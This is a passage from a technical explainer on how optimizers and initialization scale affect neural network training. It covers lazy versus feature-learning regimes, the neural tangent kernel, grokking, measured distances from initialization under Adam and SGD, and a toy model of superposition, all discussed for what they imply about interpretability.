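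If Muon tends to learn separate solutions where SGD learns a shared one, an explanation that a researcher works out for one task should apply to other tasks less often in a Muon-trained network than in an SGD-trained one. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon's image features transfer best, which seems to conflict with this prediction. Both may be true, because a new linear classifier benefits from having many features available, even if the network never used the same feature for two tasks.

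## Lazy training and feature learning, from 2018

The predictions above assume that training changes a network's hidden features, but it doesn't have to. In 2018 theorists showed that a very wide network can fit its training data with its hidden features almost unchanged, which is called the lazy regime. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, these features change substantially. Any link between distance from initialization and readability depends on the regime, which the optimizer only partly determines.

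### A network as a linear model

Let $f(w,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$ on input $x$, and let $w_0$ be the initial weights. For small enough changes to the weights,

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is the tangent-line approximation from calculus, with many weights in place of one variable. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but not in $x$, so the model can still compute complicated functions of its input. The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ acts as a list of features of $x$, one per weight. The initial weights $w_0$ fix these features, so training only sets the coefficient on each one.

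Now train this linear model by gradient descent with tiny steps on the squared error, $\frac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. The weights move at the rate $-\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_w f(w_0,x_i)$. Taking the inner product with the gradient at any input $x$ gives the rate at which the output there changes:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

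The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If $K$ is large for two photographs, a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other.

In a real network, the gradients change as the weights move, and $K$ changes with them. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that under their scaling, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, $K$ approaches a fixed function at initialization and stays there throughout training. Training with squared error then amounts to kernel regression, an older method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. The limiting kernel depends on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights, and is not learned from the data.

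The hidden features stay nearly fixed because the output sums so many neurons that each one needs to change only slightly. Jacot and colleagues point out that these changes still matter collectively, and that the lower layers do learn. A lazy network therefore trains its hidden layers as well as its last one, but the learning in the hidden layers is spread thinly over all their neurons.

### What makes a network lazy

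*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that width is not the underlying cause of lazy training, because nearly any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

This happens even in a model with one weight. Let $f(w)=\alpha(w^2-1)$, with $w$ starting at 1 and a target output of 1. The model fits when $w=\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha=1$, the weight moves from 1 to 1.41, and the slope of $f$ grows by 41%. If $\alpha=100$, the weight moves only to 1.005, and the slope grows by 0.5%. The curve has the same shape in both cases, but with $\alpha=100$ training covers such a short stretch of it that $f$ is almost linear there.

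For the squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy when

$$\|f(w_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f(w_0)\|}{\|Df(w_0)\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $Df$ is the slope with respect to the weights and $D^2f$ is the curvature. The left side equals $1/(2\alpha)$ in the one-weight example. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a network can also be lazy without meeting it.

In networks of ReLU units without biases, large initial weights have the same effect as a large $\alpha$, because scaling up the weights scales up the output. Li, Luo and Zhou (2024) extended this to deep networks in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*. They found that training is lazy whenever the initial output scale grows as a positive power of the width, whatever the details of the initialization. Very small initial weights can instead cause condensation,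 in which the weight vectors of many neurons gather around a few directions and the network behaves like a smaller one. Condensation should make a network easier to describe, since a researcher could treat each group of neurons as a single neuron.

Chizat and colleagues also showed how lazy training affects individual neurons. They generated labels with a "teacher" network of three ReLU neurons and trained a "student" with 20 on two-dimensional inputs. When the student's initial weights were small, its neurons moved to match the teacher's three directions, so the rule behind the labels could be read from them. When the initial weights were large, the neurons hardly moved and did not match those directions. The comparison is clean because both students had the same architecture and data, and both reached near-zero training loss.

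Their image experiments are less clear-cut. They trained each of two wide networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with the output multiplied by ten million.

| Network | Test accuracy, normal | Test accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

In the lazy networks, the ReLU neurons were active on the same inputs after training as before it, so collecting the images that activate each neuron would have given the same results on the untrained network. But the lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, which the normal ones fit almost perfectly, so the accuracy gap doesn't isolate the effect of frozen features.

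Chizat and colleagues concluded that image networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit. In their survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list lazy and rich learning among the field's simplifying limits, which they compare to the limits physicists use. Zhao (2026) warns in the survey *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how they learn features.

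### Width and step size

The output scale and the learning rate interact differently with each optimizer. Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons,

$$f(x)=c\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $c$ is the output scale, each $a_i$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and the initial weights in $w_i$ have a typical size of one. Suppose that a step has to change the output by about 1.

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount $s$, in the direction that reduces the loss. Each neuron's contribution to the output changes by roughly $cs$, and these changes add up across the $n$ neurons, so the output changes by about $cns$. If $c=1/\sqrt n$, the output changes by about $s\sqrt n$, so $s$ has to shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ to keep that change from growing with width. Each neuron in a wide network then barely moves. If $c=1/n$, the output changes by about $s$, so $s$ can stay the same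 at every width and the features change.

Gradient descent needs different learning rates. The gradient for each weight is proportional to $c$, so a learning rate of $\eta$ moves each weight by about $\eta c$ and the output by about $\eta nc^2$. With $c=1/\sqrt n$, the learning rate can stay constant. With $c=1/n$, it has to grow in proportion to $n$. For a width of 10,000, this gives:

| Output scale | Learning rate, sign descent | Learning rate, gradient descent | Movement of each weight | Regime |
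|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | Lazy |
| $1/n=0.0001$ | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | Rich |

Gradient descent and sign descent move the weights equally far once the learning rate is adjusted for the width. The output scale determines whether training is lazy or learns features, and the optimizer determines which learning rate that scale requires. Switching from gradient descent to sign descent while keeping a learning rate of 1 would cause no problem with the $1/n$ scale, but with the $1/\sqrt n$ scale the output would jump by about 100 instead of 1.

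The $1/\sqrt n$ scale is a natural choice because it keeps the size of the initial output near 1. At initialization the $n$ contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a size of about $\sqrt n$. The changes made by training don't cancel, because they all move the output in the same direction. Their sum grows as $n$, so under the $1/\sqrt n$ scale training can change the output far more than it needs to. Chizat and colleagues compared the $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ scales on a teacher–student task with 100 input dimensions. As the student became wider, its test error grew under the $1/\sqrt n$ scale but stayed fairly close to zero under the $1/n$ scale.

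### Adam at infinite width

A network trained with Adam can stay in the lazy regime, even though Adam enlarges small gradients. Yang and Littwin (2023) proved this in *Tensor Programs IVb*. Their theorem covers optimizers that compute each weight's update from that weight's own gradients, which include SGD, Adam and sign descent but not Muon. As the width goes to infinity, every way of scaling such a network that avoids blow-ups and other degenerate behavior leads either to feature learning or to a lazy limit. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that stays fixed while the width grows.

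For the lazy limit under Adam, Yang and Littwin replace the kernel used for gradient descent with a fixed nonlinear operator that turns errors into output changes. Under gradient descent, doubling the error on every training example doubles the resulting change in the outputs. Under sign descent with one example per batch, errors of 0.1 and 10 lead to the same update because only the sign of the error matters. With larger batches, each weight's gradient combines the errors on several examples before sign descent takes its sign, so a single kernel no longer describes the process.

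In this limit, the hidden features are as frozen as in the original theory, so fine-tuning a pretrained network would be no different from fine-tuning a randomly initialized one. Pretraining helps real language models, so training them with Adam doesn't leave them in the infinite-width lazy limit.

Adam and SGD end up in different regimes under common default settings, which combine PyTorch's standard initialization with a single learning rate for all layers. Suppose this rate is the largest at which training remains stable. The output layer sets the limit for both optimizers. It sums $n$ activations of size about one, so the learning rate can be at most about $1/n$.

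SGD and Adam then change the hidden layers by different amounts. In a hidden matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, each gradient entry is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, because the gradient passes back through output weights of that size. SGD therefore moves each hidden weight by about $1/n^{1.5}$. Each neuron adds up $n$ such changes, so its input changes by about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1% at a width of 10,000. Adam divides out the size of the gradient and moves each hidden weight by about $1/n$, so the neuron's input changes by about 1, which is as large as the input itself.

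SGD is thus lazy under these settings while Adam learns features, and Yang and Littwin suggest that this may have contributed to Adam's success. This is evidence against the conjecture that Adam stays closer to initialization. However, the difference comes from using the same learning rate for every layer. SGD also learns features if each layer has its own suitably scaled rate. The result also assumes that Adam's $\epsilon$ is negligible, and it doesn't apply to the first layer, whose neurons have a fixed number of inputs. That layer hardly moves under either optimizer.

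### The spectral condition for feature learning

At a width of 10,000, the hidden weights in this example start with a typical size of 0.01, and Adam moves each by 0.0001. Each weight changes by only about 1%, but the neurons' inputs change completely. As with the output scale, this happens because the contributions of random weights mostly cancel when they act on an input, while the changes made by training align with that input and add up.

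Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, therefore measure a matrix and its updates by their spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, or the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, their condition is

$$\|W\|_{\text{spectral}}\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},\qquad \|\Delta W\|_{\text{spectral}}\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},$$

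where $\sim$ means that the two sides stay in proportion as the width grows. If every layer meets this condition, the features and their changes keep a typical size of about one at every width. If either norm grows faster, training blows up in wide networks.

The spectral norm is the right measure because of the form that gradients take. For a single example, the gradient of a layer is the product $g\,h^\top$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output. This matrix has only one singular direction on the input side, which is $h$ itself, so the update acts on that input at full strength. Larger batches give nearly the same picture. In a layer of 300 neurons trained on CIFAR-10 images, Yang and colleagues found that the updates had a stable rank below 10 even for large batches. (Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared,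 and its maximum here is 300.)

The other common measure of distance, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It can differ greatly from the spectral norm. The table compares 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, all with a spectral norm of 1. The Muon row uses the update rule from the first section, with a gradient assumed to have full rank.

| Matrix | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
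|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (orthogonal) | 1 | 64 | 0.016 |
| SGD update from one example | 1 | 1 | 0.00024 |
| Sign descent update from one example | 1 | 1 | 0.00024 |
| Muon update | 1 | 64 | 0.016 |

The SGD update changes the weights by 1.6% in straight-line distance and the Muon update by 100%, but both can change the layer's response to the current input by the same amount. The extra distance arises because Muon's update also changes the layer's response to inputs in every other direction. A researcher who compared optimizers only by straight-line distance from initialization would conclude that Muon had changed this layer 64 times as much.

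The condition applies to the update itself, so it can be used to compare different optimizers. For an $n \times n$ hidden matrix, SGD satisfies the condition with a learning rate that doesn't depend on $n$. Sign descent needs a rate proportional to $1/n$, because the sign matrix of a single example's gradient, with entries of $+1$ and $-1$, has a spectral norm of $n$. Yang and colleagues cover SGD, Adam and similar optimizers. Muon came later, but its exact update has a spectral norm of 1 by construction.

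They tested the condition by using gradient descent to train three-layer networks, between 16 and 4,096 neurons wide, to tell airplanes from cars in 200 images. The relative change in the hidden features was about the same at every width in networks that met the condition, but fell as $1/\sqrt n$ in networks scaled as in the NTK theory. Relative change measured in the Frobenius norm was misleading here too, because it shrank with width even where the features kept changing.

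This experiment shows how much the features change, but not what they come to represent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "feature learning" to mean learning interpretable features, and they argue that a network must meet their definition to meet any other reasonable one. But meeting their definition isn't enough to make features interpretable, because hidden features could change completely and end up no easier to understand than random ones.

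### Grokking as a late exit from the lazy regime

Some networks pass through both regimes in a single training run. In grokking, the training loss falls early, but the test loss stays high for a long time before it falls too. The standard example, also popular with interpretability researchers, is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learns for this task. The transformer represents numbers as rotations around a circle and adds them by adding the angles.

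Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that the network first fits the training data with its random initial features and learns better ones only later. They studied a network simple enough to analyze by hand:

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[w_i\cdot x+\frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i\cdot x)^2\Bigr],\qquad y(x)=\frac12(\beta\cdot x)^2.$$

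Here $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the squared term and has nothing to do with Adam's $\epsilon$. The target $y$ depends on the input only through one direction, $\beta$, which is the feature to be learned. Everything the network computes depends on two averages over its neurons, the mean weight vector $\bar w$ and the matrix $M=\frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^\top$:

$$f(x)=\alpha\,\bar w\cdot x+\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\,x^\top Mx.$$

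In a wide network at random initialization, $\bar w$ is zero and $M$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The network can match the target everywhere only if $M$ becomes proportional to $\beta\beta^\top$. Inspecting $M$ at that point would reveal the feature as its one remaining direction.

With $D$ input dimensions, a lazy network, which keeps its initial kernel, needs roughly $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples to generalize, while a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$. For $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, that is about 10,000 examples compared with perhaps a few hundred. Grokking occurs between these two amounts. With 1,000 examples, for instance, a lazy network can reduce its training loss without finding the rule, and the test loss falls only when $M$ begins to align with $\beta$.

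Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay with the output scale $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and lowering it enough removed grokking. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the network stays lazy and never generalizes well. Changing the output scale also removed grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay, while the total size of the weights was growing, which counts against the earlier explanation that grokking comes from weight decay and shrinking weights. Their toy network also grokked with plain gradient descent, which counts against another earlier explanation, that grokking comes from an instability of adaptive optimizers. Adam is therefore not necessary for grokking, although it could still change when grokking happens. Kumar and colleagues say the dynamics under adaptive optimizers are less well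 understood.

Later work supports the two-phase account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, then a slow drift toward the rich one, which weight decay starts or speeds up. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to poor initialization, since smaller initial weights or larger targets also remove the delay. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as well established but the causal role of weight size as unclear.

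Grokking is the best example of readable structure that appears only after the lazy phase, but the tasks that show it have one compact rule. A network that learns thousands of features from internet text may leave the lazy regime just as fully and then represent those features in superposition. Removing the delay before test loss falls also doesn't prove that the readable algorithm forms earlier. Showing that would require checking the weights.

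### Two inferences about readability

The student–teacher experiment supports the earlier suggestion that a lazy network is hard to interpret because its hidden features are essentially random. The CIFAR-10 neurons that were active on the same images before and after training also support it.

The argument depends on the network starting from random weights and on the researcher examining its hidden activations. The network can still learn in the lazy limit, but the relative change in its activations is about $1/\sqrt n$, so at a width of 10,000 the learned part makes up roughly 0.01% of their squared length. A sparse autoencoder is scored on how well it reconstructs activations, and using dictionary entries for so small a part would improve its score very little. It could therefore describe the random features well and miss what training added.

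The opposite inference starts from the same facts. If the network is a known starting point plus a small change, one can ignore the starting point and describe only the change. The linear approximation even gives an exact form for this description. After lazy training with gradient descent, the output on a new input is

$$f(x)=f(w_0,x)+\sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where each coefficient $c_i$ reflects the errors on training example $i$ over the course of training. If a test photo has a similarity of 0.9 to a training photo with a coefficient of 2, that photo contributes 1.8 to the output. No comparably simple formula exists for a network in the rich regime.

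However, this explanation uses training examples rather than features. With a million examples it has a million terms, and the similarities come from a random network, so they may not match what a person would consider similar. A small change to the weights also isn't necessarily simple. In the width calculation, lazy training under sign descent changed every weight in the layer by 0.01, so there is no short list of changed weights to inspect.

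The second inference is stronger for fine-tuning, where researchers may already have identified the pretrained network's features. If the kernel view of language-model fine-tuning holds, the new behavior is a combination of those features. This requires that fine-tuning change the features only slightly, which the spectral norm tracks better than straight-line distance does. It also requires the earlier description of the features to be right, since any mistake would carry over to the fine-tuned model.

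## Whether Adam keeps networks near their initialization

The first half of the conjecture says that Adam leaves a network nearer its random starting weights than plain gradient descent does. In support, a commenter on a post about grokking argued that SGD favors small movements in the L2 norm and Adam in the L-infinity norm. This matches the linear models above, where the weights started at zero, so the distance they moved was equal to their norm.

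### Near in which norm?

In the earlier example of a million weights, the choice between the two norms changed which network had moved further. The spectral norm can give a different result from both. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and so 10,000 weights, the table compares moving every weight by 0.01 with moving a single weight by 0.5.

| Change to the layer | L2 | L-infinity | Spectral |
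|---|---|---|---|
| All weights by 0.01, same sign | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| All weights by 0.01, random signs | 1 | 0.01 | about 0.2 |
| One weight by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving one weight is the smaller change in L2, but it is 50 times larger than the other change in L-infinity. In the spectral norm, which change is larger depends on whether the many small changes add up or cancel. L2 and L-infinity distances can differ more in larger networks, because the L2 distance can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the L-infinity distance for $d$ weights.

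The commenter also argued that a preference for small L-infinity movement barely restricts the solution, which weakens the conjecture. The points within L-infinity distance $r$ of the start form a cube with sides of $2r$, while those within L2 distance $r$ form a ball. In two dimensions, the cube is a square with 1.27 times the area of the circle. The cube has about 400 times the volume of the ball in ten dimensions and about $10^{70}$ times in a hundred. The commenter concluded that a large network can reach far more solutions in a given number of Adam steps than in the same number of SGD steps.

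This comparison only works if the cube and the ball have similar radii. In $N$ steps, sign descent can move each weight by at most $N\eta$, and SGD can move the whole network a straight-line distance of at most $N\eta G$, where $G$ is the length of the longest gradient. The commenter assumed that SGD's learning rate is no larger than Adam's and that the gradients aren't too long. If $G$ were as large as $\sqrt d$, the ball would contain the cube. People often give SGD a much larger learning rate than Adam. Volume also counts weight settings rather than functions, and many settings compute the same function.

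Weight decay favors small weights rather than small movements from their random starting values. The commenter expected this L2 preference to compete with Adam's L-infinity preference, and to dominate once the network fits its training data.

The commenter also suspected that the theory of lazy training doesn't carry over to Adam. Yang and Littwin proved that a version of it does, so an extremely wide network could stay near its initialization under either optimizer. Researchers have to measure how far ordinary networks move.

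### Measured distances

Khromov and Singh (2023) compared Adam and SGD in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, a study of how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons on MNIST1D, a classification dataset with 4,000 training examples. Both optimizers had a base learning rate of 0.005 and the same schedule. Training ended when the length of the gradient fell to 0.01, which took 1,100 passes through the data with Adam and 83,000 with SGD.

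The Adam networks became far more sensitive to their inputs, and their weights also traveled farther. This held at equal epochs and at the end of each run. Khromov and Singh suggest that the longer travel explains the greater sensitivity.

Their distance is the sum of the movements between saved checkpoints, so it measures the length of the path rather than how far the weights end up from where they started. The two can differ greatly. In a random walk in a very high-dimensional space, 10,000 steps lead only about 100 step lengths away. Real training also doubles back. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) trained image and language models with AdamW and with SGD with momentum. In most experiments, the gradient measured just after a step tended to push the weights back the way they had come.

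Using the same learning rate for both optimizers also made a long path more likely for Adam. This network has 12,800 weights, so an Adam step at a rate of 0.005 can be up to about $0.005\times\sqrt{12{,}800}\approx0.57$ long. An SGD step at that rate is only 0.00005 long once the gradient's length is 0.01. But SGD's path was shorter even though it trained for 75 times as many epochs.

Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, measured net distance instead. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the L2 distance between the current and final weights. At the first step, this is the distance between the initialization and the solution. This distance was larger with Adam than with SGD, with or without momentum, and Adam covered it at a more regular pace.

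Here too, SGD may have moved less far from initialization than Adam partly because its learning rates were unusually low. For this comparison, Guille-Escuret and colleagues list the same three rates for every optimizer, from 0.0001 to 0.001, but their default for SGD with momentum on this task was 0.01.

They also found that Adam's gradients were less aligned with the direction of the final weights. They conjecture that Adam takes larger effective steps in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and so travels further along them. If so, some of the extra distance Adam travels hardly affects the training loss and may have little to do with what the network learned.

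The 2026 measurements come from a less common kind of network. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization*, studied networks with a built-in limit on how much the output can change with the input. Each layer trains a matrix $W$ but applies

$$M=\gamma W(\alpha I+W^\top W)^{-1/2},$$

which turns each singular value $s$ of $W$ into $\gamma s/\sqrt{\alpha+s^2}$, a number that can never exceed $\gamma$. They trained networks of 5 to 30 layers to recognize Higgs bosons in simulated particle collisions, starting from five different initial scales. For each run they recorded the largest value of $\|W_t-W_0\|/\|W_0\|$, the distance from the initial weights relative to their size.

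The weights moved a lot with AdamW and usually much less with SGD, so Juston and colleagues place AdamW in the rich regime and SGD in a lazier one. However, many of the SGD networks had learned almost nothing, with test results close to random guessing. Both optimizers started with a learning rate of 0.001. Large initial weights put the singular values on the flat part of the curve above, where small gradients shrink SGD's steps but not AdamW's. The SGD networks may have stayed near their initialization because they failed to train, not because SGD found a good solution nearby.

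The movement of $W$ is also a poor guide to the regime in these networks, because the weights could move far without much effect on the layer. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, doubling a singular value of $W$ from 10 to 20 changes the corresponding singular value of $M$ only from 0.995 to 0.999.

### Does the initial scale still matter after training?

A network can move far from its initialization and still depend on it. If every training run added 5 to every weight, all the networks would end up far from their starting points, but the differences between them would stay the same. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests how much the trained network depends on the scale of its initial weights.

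Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten random seeds for each. The main experiment covered five optimizers and five batch sizes, for a total of 6,250 runs. Each run started with a learning rate of 0.001, which fell gradually over 300 epochs. They kept each run's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They then averaged test accuracy over the seeds, and they call the gap in this average between the best and worst scales initialization memory.

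| Optimizer, batch size 128 | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |

With SGD, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every initial scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Momentum barely helped at this batch size, but at a batch size of 16 it cut SGD's gap between scales from 22.8 points to 10.9. Adam's gap at batch size 16 was 1.6 points. The Adam runs used no weight decay and did about as well as the AdamW and Muon runs, which used a little, so weight decay doesn't explain Adam's advantage.

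The size of the final weights showed the same contrast. Networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights under SGD, while Adam, AdamW and Muon brought networks with different initial scales to a common range.

Batch normalization probably accounts for part of the difference. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so doubling the layer's weights halves the gradient without changing what the layer computes. SGD's step is then half as long while the weights are twice as large, so the relative change falls to a quarter. Adam's step stays the same length, so its relative change is only halved. The largest initial scale is 25 times the smallest, and across that range the relative change from an early step shrinks about 625-fold with SGD and 25-fold with Adam. At the largest scales, SGD may have been close to lazy training.

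When Das and colleagues extended the SGD runs to 5,000 epochs, the gap stayed at about 26 points. SGD needs some change besides longer training to lose its dependence on the initial scale, and they propose a formula for how quickly that dependence fades.

### Forgetting timescales

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much a network has forgotten. They propose three others, each of which adds up a quantity over all $K$ training steps:

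$$T_{\text{SGD}}=\frac1b\sum_{k<K}\eta_k^2,\qquad T_{L_2}=\lambda\sum_{k<K}\eta_k,\qquad T_{\text{adapt}}=\sum_{k<K}\eta_k.$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an L2 penalty on the weights. The first sum describes forgetting from SGD's noisy, finite steps, the second from the penalty, and the third from the rescaling in adaptive methods. The learning rate is squared in the first sum, so a rate of 0.001 makes that sum tiny.

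The SGD results fit the first formula fairly well. The table applies it to their experiments without an L2 penalty, ignoring learning rate decay and using 300 epochs except where marked.

| Batch size | Learning rate | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 (5,000 epochs) | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
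| 16 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 470 | 4.5 |

The gap falls almost steadily as $T_{\text{SGD}}$ rises, even though batch size, learning rate and training time all vary. It also falls as $T_{L_2}$ rises. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, an L2 penalty that brings $T_{L_2}$ to 0.94 leaves a gap of 17.4 points, and one that brings it to 4.7 leaves less than one point. For Adam in the main experiment, $T_{\text{adapt}}$ is about 94 at a batch size of 128. The formulas leave out unknown constants, so this number isn't directly comparable with SGD's 0.0007, but it is more than 100,000 times as large.

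The reasoning comes from a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product should match a target. Suppose the target is 4, $a$ starts at 2 and $b$ at 1. With the squared error, the gradient for $a$ is $2(ab-4)\,b$ and the gradient for $b$ is $2(ab-4)\,a$. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $a^2$ and $b^2$ therefore change at the same rate, and their difference keeps its initial value of 3. Training ends at about $a=2.40$ and $b=1.67$, and a different initial difference would have led to a different solution.

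A finite gradient descent step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference $a^2-b^2$ by $1-4\eta^2(ab-4)^2$, so each step shrinks it only in proportion to $\eta^2$. An L2 penalty shrinks the difference in proportion to $\eta$. Adaptive methods also change it in proportion to $\eta$, so their timescale grows as $1/\eta$ rather than $1/\eta^2$.

Although sign descent changes $a^2-b^2$, the solution still depends on the starting point. In this example, sign descent raises $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, so it preserves $a-b$ instead. It ends at about $a=2.56$ and $b=1.56$, where $a^2-b^2$ has grown from 3 to 4.12. The two-weight model therefore explains why dependence on the starting point fades slowly under SGD better than it explains why it fades quickly under Adam. Das and colleagues treat the three formulas as a way to organize their results, not as a theorem about image networks.

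The main comparison also puts SGD at a disadvantage because its learning rate of 0.001 is ordinary for Adam but low for SGD. Das and colleagues chose that rate as a diagnostic rather than as a good way to train. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an L2 penalty of 0.01, SGD's gap was 0.3 points at both batch sizes they tested. A standard tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images reduced the gap to 0.0 points at a batch size of 128, with a test accuracy of 94.2%, the highest in the study. SGD can therefore eliminate the effect of the initial scale, but only with suitable settings.

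These experiments also don't measure how far any network moved from its initialization. Das and colleagues compared the sizes of the initial and final weights, but two sets of weights that both have length 10 can be anywhere from 0 to 20 apart. They also varied only the initial scale, not the random seed. Two Adam networks with different seeds could reach the same accuracy while their corresponding neurons represent different features, which would matter for interpreting them.

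### Where the premise holds

Adam's update rule only loosely limits how far each weight can move. In the ResNet-9 experiment at a batch size of 128, Adam took about 94,000 steps. Even with the decaying learning rate, a weight whose gradient always had the same sign could have moved by about 47, and weights in such networks usually start with magnitudes well below 1. None of these studies reports the largest change to a single weight, so the claim that Adam stays closer to initialization in L-infinity distance rests on the update rule rather than on measurements.

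In L2, the evidence is against the premise that Adam keeps networks near their initialization. Adam or AdamW moved the weights further than SGD in all three comparisons, although one measured the length of the path and another included many SGD networks that had barely learned. All three also used learning rates that suit Adam better, so it is still unknown how the distances compare when both optimizers are well tuned. Adam also depends on the initial scale much less than SGD does at a low learning rate, which doesn't support the premise either.

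Closeness to random initialization is therefore a poor explanation for any difference in interpretability between Adam and SGD networks. If lazy training leaves hidden features close to random and hard to interpret, networks trained with SGD at a low learning rate from large initial weights are the most likely to have such features.

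## Superposition and single-meaning neurons in small models, from 2022

Distance from initialization is at best an indirect guide to readability, so it makes sense to measure readability directly. That is hard in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the features it represents. Small networks trained on artificial data avoid this problem, because the experimenter creates the features and can check which neurons respond to each one.

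### When features share dimensions

The five-feature network described earlier is one case of a general model that Elhage and colleagues studied. It takes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it to $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is absent with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss multiplies each squared error by the feature's importance $I_i$, which stands for how much that feature would help a real network with its task:

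$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2.$$

If only feature $i$ is present, at full strength, its contribution to the loss is

$$I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\bigr)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The first term favors representing the feature. The sum penalizes interference, meaning false readings of absent features. Without the ReLU, any overlap between directions increases the loss, and the best solution keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss here, and a negative bias removes small positive readings, as the threshold did in the pentagon example. Interference then matters mainly when several features are present at once.

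The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be present with probability $p=1-S$, and let their importances be 1 and $I\le1$. The network can keep the more important feature and always guess the average for the other, at a cost of $I(p/3-p^2/4)$. Or it can store the two as opposites, $h=x_1-x_2$. With zero biases, this is exact unless both are present, when each reconstruction is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The cost is $p^2(1+I)/6$, so storing both is better when

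$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

The table gives the losses for two equally important features.

| How often each feature is present | Loss, one feature kept | Loss, both stored as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

If the extra feature is only a tenth as important, storing both is worthwhile below 16% instead of 57%. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of sharp switch, which they call a phase change, both in theory and in trained networks. In a larger model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features went into superposition first as sparsity increased, and eventually all the features did.

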